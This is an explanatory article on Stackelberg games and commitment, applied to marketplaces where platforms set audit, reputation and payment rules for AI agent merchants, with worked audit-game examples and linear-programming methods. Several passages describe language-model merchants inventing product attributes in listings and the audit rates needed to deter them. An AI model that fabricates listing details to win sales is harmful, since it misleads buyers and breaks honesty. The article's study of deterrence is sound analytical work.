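# Stackelberg rules for AI agents: can a platform's committed rule shape how a language model behaves?

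## What does it mean for a platform to lead and an AI agent to follow?

A Stackelberg game is a model in which a leader commits to a course of action and a follower, who sees the commitment, then picks the action that is best for itself. It is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934 in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* ("Market Structure and Equilibrium"). He used it to study an industry in which one firm moves before its rival, and researchers have since applied it to the protection of infrastructure, supply chains and electrical grids.

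A newer application is the online marketplace where AI agents trade. An AI agent here is a program that uses a large language model (a system that produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) to take actions such as searching a catalogue, writing a product listing, making an offer, or paying. The platform that hosts the marketplace sets the rules before any agent acts, so the platform is a natural leader and the agent, or the business behind it, is a natural follower.

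### Two firms, first together and then in order

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for what each player gets under every combination of strategies. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research on language-model agents by these three elements and by the information each player has when it chooses. A language-model agent is a slightly unusual player in this scheme because its possible moves include every text it could write.

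In Stackelberg's own, much simpler case, two firms sell the same good and each decides how much to make. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. A firm that makes $q_1$ while its rival makes $q_2$ earns $q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2)$. For any given $q_2$, the firm earns the most by making $q_1 = (12 - q_2)/2$. That quantity is its *best response*, the action with the highest payoff given what the other player does.

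Suppose first that the firms choose at the same time. If each makes 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither firm can gain by changing its output alone, because the best response to 4 is $(12-4)/2 = 4$. Game theorists call a pair of strategies a *Nash equilibrium* when each is a best response to the other.

Now one firm chooses its quantity $q_1$ first. The other firm sees the choice, and the leader can't change it. The follower will produce $(12 - q_1)/2$, and the leader can account for this when choosing $q_1$. The price will also be $(12 - q_1)/2$, so the leader earns $q_1(12 - q_1)/2$, which peaks at $q_1 = 6$.

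| | First firm makes | Second firm makes | Price | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| First firm leads | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |

The leader gains 2 and the follower loses 7, though nobody has tricked the follower. With 6 units already on their way to market, its best choice is to make 3. If it made 4 as before, it would earn only 8.

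The leader profits only because it cannot revise its choice, which matters a good deal for platforms. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would earn 20.25 by making 4.5, instead of 18 by making 6, so it would cut back if it could. A rival who expected this would make more than 3 to begin with, and the two firms would move back towards making 4 each. A *commitment* is therefore a choice that the leader cannot or will not change after the follower has acted.

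Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a reference work that pairs the terms of game theory with those of machine learning, gives the general definition. Write $x$ for the leader's strategy, $y$ for the follower's, $u_L$ for the leader's payoff and $BR(x)$ for the set of the follower's best responses to $x$. The leader solves

$$\max_{x} \; \max_{y \in BR(x)} \; u_L(x, y).$$

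The leader's solution together with the follower's response to it is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. The inner maximum matters only when the follower has more than one best response. The "strong" version of the equilibrium, written here, breaks such ties in the leader's favor. The "weak" version replaces the inner maximum with a minimum, which breaks them against the leader. Ties never arise in the duopoly, because the follower has exactly one best response to each output the leader might choose. They are harder to ignore in games with few actions. In the two-action example that Garrido-Merchán works through, the follower's best responses are tied at the leader's optimum.

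A player may also choose at random with fixed probabilities, which is called a *mixed strategy*. Players then compare *expected payoffs*, the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Platforms often use mixed strategies. For example, a marketplace might inspect one listing in ten at random, without revealing which one.

### From quantities to rules

Stackelberg's leader commits to a number, but a platform more often commits to a *rule*, meaning a mapping, fixed in advance, from what it observes to what it does. For example, it might inspect a tenth of all listings, keep 5 percent of each sale, or lower a seller's rating by a set amount for each complaint. The platform is the leader because it commits to the rule before the merchant acts, even though the inspection or rating cut comes afterward. The merchant therefore chooses knowing how the platform will respond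 to each choice.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated marketplace with this structure. The merchants are language models that write product listings and can invent attributes the products lack. The platform commits to a formula that lowers a merchant's reputation based on buyers' complaints, and a merchant with a lower reputation sells to fewer buyers. In theory, each merchant then writes listings in whatever way brings it the most sales over time, and the platform looks for the formula that leaves consumers best off given how the merchants respond.

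Live marketplaces have some of the same parts. In mid-2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened one where AI agents hire one another and pay in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to an ordinary currency. Each agent has a single persistent identity that gathers reputation across all its work, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), and complex jobs settle through escrow, which holds payment until a condition is met. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents* adds that a partner firm supplies the system for handling disputes between agents. A shared standard, ERC-8004, covers some of the same functions. The ethereum.org page *AI agents* describes it as providing public registries on a blockchain for agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks of their work. A reputation rule needs more than a registry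 of feedback, because someone still has to set the penalty for a bad report.

Amazon's rule for agents is incomplete in a different way. Under Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, every AI agent that uses its services must identify itself as an automated system, comply with a new Agent Policy, and stop when Amazon asks it to. Amazon published these requirements in advance, but it describes its own actions only loosely, saying it "may restrict their access in certain instances". To work out a best response, a seller would need to know which instances. Some sellers were also unsure whether the rule covered them, and asked under the notice whether software that only fetches orders, or an outside reimbursement service, would count as an agent.

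A platform can also lead by deciding which actions agents can take. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which up to 100 customers and 300 businesses each have an AI agent acting for them. The customers want a meal with particular dishes and amenities, or a contractor with particular services. The agents have five actions: search, send a message, propose an order, pay, and fetch new messages. Only the customers' agents can search, so a business's agent has to wait for a customer's agent to contact it. The platform also decides how many results a search returns, which turned out to matter a lot.

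### The audit game

A much smaller game is enough to illustrate the theory. A merchant lists a product on a platform and either describes it honestly or lies. The platform either audits the listing or doesn't, and an audit always exposes a lie. Each cell gives the merchant's payoff, then the platform's.

| | Platform does not audit | Platform audits |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant is honest** | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
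| **Merchant lies** | 2, −5 | −8, −1 |

An honest merchant gets 0 whether or not the platform audits. An undetected lie brings the merchant extra sales worth 2, while an audited lie leaves the merchant at −8 after the penalty. Each audit costs the platform 1, whether or not the merchant lied. An undetected lie costs the platform 5, which could represent refunds and buyers who don't come back.

Suppose the platform commits to auditing one listing in ten. A lie then has an expected payoff of $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-8) = 1$. Honesty has a payoff of 0, so the merchant's best response is to lie. If the platform keeps the penalty at −8 but raises the published audit rate to one listing in two, the expected payoff of a lie drops to $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times (-8) = -3$, and the best response is honesty.

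The platform faces the same temptation as the duopoly leader. Once the merchant has written an honest listing, the platform gets −1 if it audits and 0 if it doesn't. Even a platform that has announced a high audit rate would therefore prefer to skip the audit on each such listing.

### Who is the follower?

With an AI agent, there are two candidates for "the merchant" in the table, whereas a human shopkeeper would clearly be the merchant.

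One is the model, which receives a prompt and writes a listing. The prompt contains its instructions and perhaps some facts that the platform displays, such as a star rating. The other is the *operator*, the person or firm that deploys the agent and writes the prompt. The payoffs in the table are the operator's gains and losses. If the platform takes 8 from the merchant's account, the model itself loses nothing. If a deployed model does not learn from its sales, the loss can change its next listing only if some sign of it appears in the prompt and the model connects that sign with what it wrote before.

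Amazon's notice treats the operator as the party to the agreement. The duties describe how an agent must behave, but the seller accepts them by continuing to use the service. A reputation like the one on OKX attaches to the agent's identity instead, so an operator could presumably put another model behind the same identity and keep its reputation.

The operator can respond to a platform's rule by rewriting the prompt or replacing the model. *Project Deal* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives some evidence on how much difference each makes. It describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which 69 Anthropic employees each had an agent buy and sell real belongings for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the median price was 12 dollars. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market that randomly assigned each person's agent to Claude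 Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for 65 dollars through Opus and 38 dollars through Haiku.

The prompt seemed to matter far less. Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard, but once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices those employees had set, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on what they earned or paid. The agents did follow at least some instructions, since one employee asked for the style of a down-on-his-luck cowboy and got it in every message. This was a friendly market among volunteers from one company, and the instructions concerned haggling rather than lying, so the result is weak evidence that prompts don't matter to a platform's rule. It does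 suggest that rewriting a prompt may not change results the way the operator intended.

An operator also has to notice that something is wrong. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the deals Haiku made for them. A firm that watches its revenue would likely be more alert than an employee trading ping-pong balls. Over weeks or months, such firms will adapt to a platform's rule, and the platform may adapt in turn. But within a single listing, the model acts on its prompt without the operator's involvement.

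### The assumption underneath

Every calculation above assumed that the follower plays its best response. The duopoly leader produces 6 because it expects the follower to produce 3, and a platform that audits half of all listings expects a merchant to see that lying has a payoff of −3 and stop. This assumption is a fair first approximation for an operator with money at stake, but much less obviously so for a language model.

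The agents in Magentic Marketplace had instructions to get their customers the most value for money, but customers did worse when Bansal and colleagues let the search return a hundred results instead of three. In a market of 100 customers and 300 Mexican restaurants, total consumer welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. A platform that had planned for payoff-maximising agents would have expected no harm, because such agents could have ignored the extra results. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a business 10 to 30 times more advantage from answering fast than from making a good offer. These models date from 2025 and earlier, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that their own design choices contributed to the drop in welfare.

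Yang and colleagues raise the same worry about merchants. A language model is sensitive to how its prompt is worded and may never trace a lost sale to the attribute it made up, so "a rule tuned against an optimal adversary need not move it". In the audit game, such a merchant would keep lying at an audit rate of one half, losing 3 per listing on average, while the operator pays for the audits and buyers are still misled. If a platform commits to a rule that makes honesty the best response, will a prompted language model become honest?

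## Why does committing first help, and how is the best rule computed?

Suppose the platform in the audit game can't commit, and it and the merchant choose at the same time. Then no pair of definite choices is stable. If the merchant is honest, the platform saves money by not auditing. If the platform doesn't audit, the merchant does better by lying. But if the merchant lies, the platform does better by auditing, and then the merchant does better by being honest. In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random.

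### The audit game, solved twice

Write $p$ for the probability of an audit and $q$ for the probability of a lie. A player randomizes only between actions with equal expected payoffs, since otherwise it would always take the better one. So the merchant must expect the same from lying as from honesty, which is worth 0:

$$2(1-p) - 8p = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.2.$$

The platform has to be indifferent too. It loses 1 if it audits, whatever the merchant does, and 5 if it skips the audit and the merchant lies, so $5q = 1$ and $q = 0.2$. The platform audits a fifth of the time, the merchant lies a fifth of the time, and their expected payoffs are −1 and 0. Audits account for 0.2 of the platform's expected loss. The other 0.8 comes from unaudited lies, which happen with probability $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ and lose the platform 5 each.

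Oddly, each side's probability in this equilibrium depends on the *other* side's payoffs. If the platform makes the penalty harsher, so that an audited lie leaves the merchant at −18 instead of −8, the equilibrium audit rate falls to 0.1. But the merchant still lies a fifth of the time, because $q$ depends on the platform's payoffs, which haven't changed. Without commitment, the harsher penalty therefore doesn't help the platform, which still loses 1.

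If the platform commits to an audit rate $p$ above 0.2, a lie loses the merchant money on average, so the merchant is honest. The platform then pays only for its audits, and its payoff is $-p$. If $p$ is below 0.2, the merchant lies and the platform's payoff is $-5(1-p) - p = -5 + 4p$.

| Committed audit rate | Merchant's best response | Platform's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lie | −5 |
| 0.1 | lie | −4.6 |
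| 0.19 | lie | −4.24 |
| 0.21 | be honest | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | be honest | −0.5 |
| 1 | be honest | −1 |

The best rule is to audit just over a fifth of listings, which gives the platform about −0.2. The audit rate is almost the same as before, but the merchant no longer lies. Without commitment, the platform would soon stop auditing a merchant that was always honest, so complete honesty could not last. Commitment prevents the platform from stopping. The merchant still gets 0, so the platform gains 0.8 without making the merchant worse off, whereas the follower in the duopoly lost 7. A harsher penalty now helps the platform too. If the penalty is −18 instead of −8, the platform needs to audit only a little over a tenth of listings, and its loss halves.

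The first and last rows of the table show the two commitments without randomness. Never auditing gives the platform −5, and always auditing gives it −1, which is no better than it did without commitment. So in this game the whole gain comes from committing to a probability.

### When commitment helps

The general result is due to von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*. They took any two-player game with finitely many actions, let one player commit to a mixed strategy that the other sees, and compared the leader's payoffs with what the same player gets when both choose at once. Roughly, the leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium. Part of the reason is simple. A leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in its favorite Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response to that, so if the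 follower plays it, the leader gets its old payoff, and some other commitment may be better still. (The "if" matters because the follower may have other best responses, as the merchant does at an audit rate of exactly 0.2.)

Their theorem also covers *correlated equilibria*, a broader class than Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player their own action, and each player finds it best to obey. A traffic light is the usual example. The theorem holds for this class even though a mediator seems able to help a player in ways that commitment can't.

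*Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (Conitzer and Korzhyk, 2011) gives a short proof that, with one follower, a leader who commits does at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium. The correlated equilibrium that is best for the leader maximizes its payoff under two groups of constraints: the follower must want to obey the mediator, and so must the leader. A leader who can commit doesn't need the second group, because it will carry out its part whether or not it still wants to at the time. Removing constraints can't lower the maximum, so the leader gets at least as much by committing, provided that it may also send the follower recommendations. The paper then shows that with one follower the leader loses nothing by always sending the same recommendation, which tells the follower nothing, so an ordinary commitment does just as well.

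One can watch this happen in the audit game. With all the constraints in place, only one correlated equilibrium exists, and it is the Nash equilibrium from before:

| Outcome | All constraints | Platform's constraints removed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no audit | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| Honest, audit | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Lie, no audit | 0.16 | 0 |
| Lie, audit | 0.04 | 0 |
| Platform's payoff | −1 | −0.2 |

The constraints that disappear are exactly the platform's temptations, chiefly the temptation to skip the audit of a merchant it believes to be honest.

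Commitment adds nothing in a finite *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The follower's best response is whatever hurts the leader most, so the leader's best commitment is the mixed strategy with the highest worst-case payoff. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this payoff equals the Nash equilibrium payoff, so a leader neither gains nor loses by announcing its equilibrium probabilities. The audit game is different because the two sides' interests only partly conflict. An undetected lie lowers the platform's payoff by 5 but raises the merchant's by only 2, and auditing an honest listing lowers the platform's payoff by 1 without raising the merchant's. Both outcomes reduce the combined payoff, and commitment lets the platform avoid some of that loss.

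A leader that can't randomize may do better by not committing first. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and pays 1 if they don't. If they choose at the same time, each shows heads half the time, and both expect 0. If the first player has to commit to one side, the second shows the other side and the first loses 1.

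A platform could make this mistake by publishing its audit schedule. Suppose it announces that it will audit every fifth listing in order of arrival. A merchant that keeps count will be honest on the fifth listing and lie on the other four, so the platform's average payoff is $(-1 - 4 \times 5)/5 = -4.2$. If the platform instead audited slightly more than a fifth of listings at random, it would do almost the same amount of work and get about −0.2.

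On the other hand, definite commitments can help a great deal in some games, as Stackelberg's duopoly did. Conitzer and Korzhyk use a standard small example, where each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's:

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. Without commitment, the leader therefore plays Up, the follower plays Left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to Down, which it would never play otherwise, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 2.

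The leader can do even better by randomizing. If it always plays Down, the follower strictly prefers Right, getting 1 instead of 0. The follower will still choose Right if the leader sometimes plays Up, as long as the probability of Up stays below one half. Playing Up with probability 0.49 gives the leader an expected payoff of $0.49 \times 3 + 0.51 \times 2 = 2.49$.

The same argument works whenever a definite commitment leaves the follower with a single best response and the leader would rather do something else once that response is fixed. The leader can then move a little probability towards the action it prefers without changing the follower's response. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) uses this idea to prove that, in games without accidental ties, if the leader's *best* commitment is a definite action, that action and the follower's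 response were already a Nash equilibrium. The theorem doesn't apply to the duopoly because its firms can choose any quantity, and the follower adjusts its output to every small change in the leader's.

All of this assumes that the leader can commit to an exact rule, but a real platform might promise only a range. In the audit game, promising to audit *at least* 21 percent of listings works as well as promising exactly 21 percent, since a platform facing honest merchants will audit no more than it must. But promising at least 15 percent doesn't help, because both sides can still settle back at 0.2 and 0.2, which gives the platform −1 again.

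*The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies partial promises of this kind in general. If the leader's possible promises divide its actions into intervals that don't overlap, its payoff falls between the payoffs from choosing simultaneously and from full commitment. With other sets of possible promises, the leader's payoff can be lower than its worst payoff without commitment. Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem is about full commitment, so a platform that can make only some kinds of promise shouldn't assume that it applies.

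### Ties at the threshold

At an audit rate of exactly 0.2, the merchant is indifferent between honesty and lying. The platform gets −0.2 if the merchant is then honest, as in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and −4.2 if it lies, as in the weak one.

A platform worried about the weak case can audit a little more. At 0.21 it gets −0.21, and at 0.201 it gets −0.201. A smaller margin is always better, so under weak tie-breaking there is no best rule. The platform's payoff can get arbitrarily close to −0.2 but never reach it. Theorists usually assume strong tie-breaking, largely because it guarantees that a best commitment exists.

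The strong version has a better justification than convenience, though. Suppose the merchant would lie when the audit rate is exactly 0.2. Then the platform has no best rule, because it could improve on any rate above 0.2 by moving slightly closer to 0.2, so the two sides can't be in equilibrium. In this game's only equilibrium, the platform audits at 0.2 and the merchant breaks the tie in the platform's favor by telling the truth.

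In practice, a platform should set its audit rate with a margin above the threshold. Auditing 25 percent of listings instead of 20 costs an extra 0.05 per listing, whereas falling just short of the threshold costs about 4. How large the margin should be depends on how reliably the follower picks its best response, which is very uncertain for a language model.

Some ties remain no matter how large the margin is. Suppose an honest merchant can ship today or next week at the same cost, but slow shipping lowers the platform's payoff by 1. No audit rate gives the merchant a reason to prefer fast shipping, so the platform's payoff from its best rule could be anywhere from −1.2 to −0.2, depending on how fast the merchant ships.

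This is why the theorem needs careful wording. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), an earlier version of the work, shows that the leader's equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in games without such coincidences. Otherwise, the comparison with Nash equilibrium is between whole sets of payoffs. In the shipping example, the Nash payoffs run from −1.8 to −1. Commitment raises the top of the range to −0.2 and the bottom to −1.2. But a platform that commits can still get −1.2, which is worse than the −1 it would get in the best Nash equilibrium without commitment.

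### One linear program for each follower action

In the audit game, one can find the best rule by looking at a table. For larger games, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a general method in 2006. The leader's payoff depends on what the follower does, which depends in turn on the leader's rule, so the method takes each follower action in turn. For each action, it considers only the commitments that make that action a best response, and finds the one that is best for the leader. The best of these results across all follower actions is the leader's best rule.

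Each step is a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Write $x_i$ for the probability that the leader gives to its action $i$, and $u_L(i,j)$ and $u_F(i,j)$ for the payoffs of the leader and the follower when the follower plays $j$. For a chosen follower action $j$, the program is

$$\max_x \sum_i x_i\, u_L(i,j)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i\, u_F(i,j) \;\ge\; \sum_i x_i\, u_F(i,k) \quad \text{for every follower action } k,$$

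where the $x_i$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The constraint means that $j$ pays the follower at least as much as any alternative $k$. Because the inequality isn't strict, it allows ties, so the method finds the strong version of the equilibrium.

The audit game needs two programs:

- **"Honest".** Maximize $-p$ subject to $0 \ge 2 - 10p$. The constraint requires $p \ge 0.2$, so the best choice is $p = 0.2$, which gives −0.2.
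- **"Lie".** Maximize $-5 + 4p$ subject to $2 - 10p \ge 0$. Now $p$ can be at most 0.2, so the best choice is again $p = 0.2$, which gives −4.2.

The platform keeps the first answer. Both programs give the same audit rate and differ only in the assumption about what the merchant does at the tie.

If no commitment makes a particular action the follower's best response, the program for that action has no solution, and the leader moves on to the next. Standard software solves linear programs quickly, and the method needs only one for each follower action, so the running time grows manageably with the size of the game. Conitzer and Korzhyk also merged all these programs into one. The merged program was usually faster in their tests on games with 50 actions per player, although early experiments suggested that it might not scale as well to larger games.

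The method needs a list of the follower's actions. A merchant that writes free text could produce far more listings than any computer could go through, so someone first has to sort the possible listings into a few classes, such as "honest" and "lie". A poor sorting limits how good the computed rule can be.

When nobody can write down a usable list, the leader has to use the general definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium, which puts one optimization problem inside another (a *bilevel* problem). The leader chooses a rule in the outer problem, and the follower chooses a response to it in the inner one.

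Adjusting the rule bit by bit and watching the results can fail in the audit game. At an audit rate of 0.21 the merchant is honest, so every audit seems to waste money. If the platform keeps cutting audits for that reason, the rate drops below 0.2, the merchant starts to lie, and the platform's payoff falls from about −0.2 to about −4.2. In *Stackelberg POMDP*, Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for leaders that learn by trial and error. If such a leader considers only how its actions affect the current play, and ignores how its rule shapes the followers' responses, its updates can lower its payoff on average.

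### Unknown merchants, and several at once

So far the platform has known exactly what the merchant stands to gain. Suppose instead that most merchants gain 2 from an undetected lie, as before, but a few gain 8. Either kind gets −8 if the lie is audited. The second kind stays honest only if $8(1-p) - 8p \le 0$, so the audit rate $p$ must be at least 0.5. Game theorists call these two kinds of merchant follower *types*, and assume that the leader knows how common each type is but not which one it faces.

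The platform now has two sensible rules. It can audit at 0.2 and accept lies from the second type, or audit at 0.5 and keep everyone honest.

| Share of merchants who gain 8 | Payoff at 0.2 | Payoff at 0.5 | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.4 | −0.5 | audit 20%, tolerate some lies |
| 10% | −0.6 | −0.5 | audit 50%, no lies |

The switch comes at a share of 7.5 percent. Below that, the best rule leaves some merchants lying, and the platform knows it.

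This was easy because the rule is a single number, so the leader only has to check each type's threshold. A rule with many parts, such as a separate audit rate for every product category, is much harder to compute. Each type may respond differently, so the leader would have to solve a separate linear program for every combination of responses. With two actions and 30 types, there are $2^{30}$ combinations, over a billion.

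Conitzer and Sandholm showed that the problem is *NP-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that stays fast on every large case. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. But NP-hardness describes the worst case, and people do solve useful instances. Conitzer and Korzhyk mention two deployed systems of this general kind. One randomizes the checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other randomizes the assignment of US air marshals to flights.

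When a platform has several merchants as followers, its commitment leaves them in a game with each other, and that game may have several equilibria. If the platform assumes they will reach the equilibrium it likes best, computing that equilibrium is NP-hard in general, and so is finding a good approximation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a 2020 result that the problem remains NP-hard with just two followers if the leader instead prepares for the worst equilibrium in which neither follower randomizes. The reassuring theorem is also less secure, since von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

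The best commitment is much easier to compute when the leader can send private recommendations. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's model, the leader randomly draws a combination of actions, one for each player, then tells each follower only its own action and carries out the leader's. A single linear program finds the best commitment of this kind for any number of followers.

Their example has a wildlife manager, a lion and a photographer. The manager works at one of two open spots, A or B, and wants the lion in the open, ideally at the manager's own spot. The lion only wants to avoid people and can always hide. The photographer will go out only if she has at least an even chance of finding the lion. Suppose the manager flips a coin to choose between A and B, then privately tells the lion to take the other spot. The lion is willing to go, and the photographer, who knows the plan but not the result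 of the flip, has no reason to leave home. The manager gets a payoff of 1.

Without the private tip, the manager can get no more than 0.5. If she flips a coin to choose her spot and tells nobody the result, the lion hides, since either spot might have a person in it. If she always works at A, the lion can safely use B, but no more than half the time, because otherwise the photographer would look for it there. So a platform that deals with many agents may gain by telling different agents different things, as well as by publishing one rule for all of them.

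### Committing to payments

A platform can also promise money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader that commits to a mixed strategy together with a schedule of payments to the followers, where each payment depends on the outcome of the game. Their opening example shows that the two kinds of promise can work together when neither does anything alone. The leader chooses between Top and Bottom, and each cell again gives the leader's payoff first:

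| | Leader plays Top | Leader plays Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower plays Left** | −1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Follower plays Middle** | −1, −2 | 0, 2 |
| **Follower plays Right** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The leader would like to play Bottom and have the follower play Left, which would give the leader 2. But Bottom is the leader's better action whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response to Bottom is Middle, so the leader gets 0 without commitment.

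Promising only an action doesn't help, because Right pays the follower at least as much as Left whatever the leader does, and more if there's any chance of Bottom. Promising only money doesn't help either, because when the leader plays Bottom, the follower needs a payment of 2 to give up Middle, which is the leader's whole gain.

Now suppose the leader commits to playing Top with probability 1/3 and to paying the follower 1 if the outcome is Bottom and Left. The chance of Top makes Middle less attractive, since the follower gets −2 from Middle when the leader plays Top, and the payment makes Left as good as Right. All three of the follower's actions are now worth 2/3. Assuming the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, it plays Left, and the leader gets $\tfrac{1}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{2}{3}(2-1) = \tfrac{1}{3}$. The leader can pay slightly more to avoid relying on this assumption. In the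 shipping example, a tiny bonus would induce fast shipping, which no audit rate could do.

Would a bonus for honesty help in the audit game? If the platform audits at a rate $p$ below 0.2, it has to pay honest merchants an average of $2 - 10p$ to keep them from lying. Its total cost is then

$$p + (2 - 10p) = 2 - 9p,$$

which falls as $p$ rises, all the way to 0.2, where the bonus is zero. So the platform shouldn't pay for honesty at all. Bonuses would become the cheaper tool only if an audit cost more than 10 instead of 1.

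Payments in this model go only from the leader to the followers, so they can't represent a new fine. A marketplace could get the same effect by collecting a deposit from each merchant at the start and promising to return it unless an audit finds that the merchant lied, but it would have to persuade merchants to pay the deposit.

With a single follower whose payoffs are known, allowing payments barely complicates the computation, and one linear program per follower action is still enough. When the follower's type is unknown, a leader that can neither randomize nor pay can still find its best action easily, by going through its actions one at a time and averaging over how each type would respond. If it can pay, the problem becomes hard even when it has only one action.

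Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove this by showing that the leader's problem contains an old pricing problem, in which a seller who knows only the distribution of customers' tastes must price several items for customers who each want at most one. Each of the follower's actions corresponds to an item, and a larger payment for an action corresponds to a lower price. The table below compares their results with those for commitments without payments.

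| Situation | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, known payoffs | one linear program per follower action | one linear program per follower action |
| One follower, unknown type, leader can't randomize | easy | hard* |
| One follower, unknown type, leader can randomize | NP-hard | hard* |
| Several followers, who play the Nash equilibrium best for the leader | NP-hard | NP-hard |
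| Several followers, with private recommendations | one linear program | one linear program |

*Under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than the usual one that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also study chains of commitment, in which one player commits, then a second commits, and a third responds to both. Something like this happens when a platform sets a rule for operators and each operator then sets terms for a contractor. With three players and no randomizing, linear programs again find the leader's best commitment.

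In the solution, the leader promises to pay the third player an enormous sum for doing whatever hurts the second player most, but only if the second player deviates from the leader's plan. If the second player believes the promise, it never deviates, so the leader never has to pay.

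## What must the follower see and believe for a commitment to work?

A platform's promise to audit works only if the merchant believes it. Even after publishing an audit rate, the platform would rather not audit an honest listing, and a merchant who expects it to skip the audit will lie regardless of the rate.

### A plan that stops being best

Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. The best plan today includes steps that the planner will not want to take later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate it with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but if people do build, its best option is to pay for dams and levees. People would stay away if they were sure the government would not do this. But they can predict that it will, so they build houses and the government pays to protect them.

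A cut-down version of their proof has one private decision $x$ and one later policy $\pi$. People choose $x$ according to the policy they expect, so $x = X(\pi)$, and the policymaker wants to maximize $S(x, \pi)$. The best plan satisfies

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{dX}{d\pi} = 0.$$

The second term is the expected policy's effect on what people do. A policymaker who decides after people have acted takes $x$ as fixed, so this term drops out and the condition becomes $\partial S/\partial \pi = 0$, which generally gives a different policy.

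In the audit game, $\pi$ is the audit rate and $x$ is the listing. The merchant's response jumps at an audit rate of 0.2 instead of changing smoothly, but the same logic applies. The second term is the platform's only reason to audit an honest merchant, and it disappears once the merchant has written the listing.

Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker in their model correctly weighs all the future effects of its decision and still gets a worse result than a fixed rule would give. A real platform might be tempted to abandon its audit rule when somebody points out at a budget meeting that a year of audits has found almost no lies.

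### Reputation

A platform that deals with merchants for years has more to lose by breaking its commitment than one that deals with them once. Suppose merchants review its record after every hundred listings. If they find it has stopped auditing, they never trust it again, and both sides return to the equilibrium without commitment, where the platform gets −1. By stopping, the platform gains 0.21 on each of the hundred listings before the review, or 21 in total. It then loses 0.79 on every later listing, so after 27 more listings it is worse off than if it had kept auditing. A platform that expects to stay in business should therefore keep auditing.

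This argument weakens if everyone knows when the relationship will end. In Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox (1978), a chain faces a possible competitor in each of several towns, and fighting a competitor costs the chain money. It has no reason to fight in the last town, since no later competitor will be watching. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore deters nobody, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) reviews how economists resolved the paradox. If competitors think the chain might be the kind of firm that always fights, an ordinary chain will fight early on to keep them thinking so. As the number of followers grows without limit, the leader does about as well as if it could commit.

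The audit game has a further difficulty, because the platform needs a reputation for a *probability*, that of auditing about a fifth of listings at random. When the platform skips an audit, nobody outside can tell whether the listing wasn't drawn or the platform was saving money. Merchants can only check the average audit rate, which takes many cases. They could easily check whether the platform audits every listing, but a reputation for doing so would leave the platform no better off than having no commitment.

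### Contracts that run themselves

A platform could instead give up the power to change its commitment by writing it into a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that runs automatically and that its creator no longer controls once it is deployed. The contract could hold the platform's money, use public random numbers to pick listings for audit, and pay merchants if the platform failed to audit them. It can't inspect a product, so someone still has to do that properly and report whether the listing was honest.

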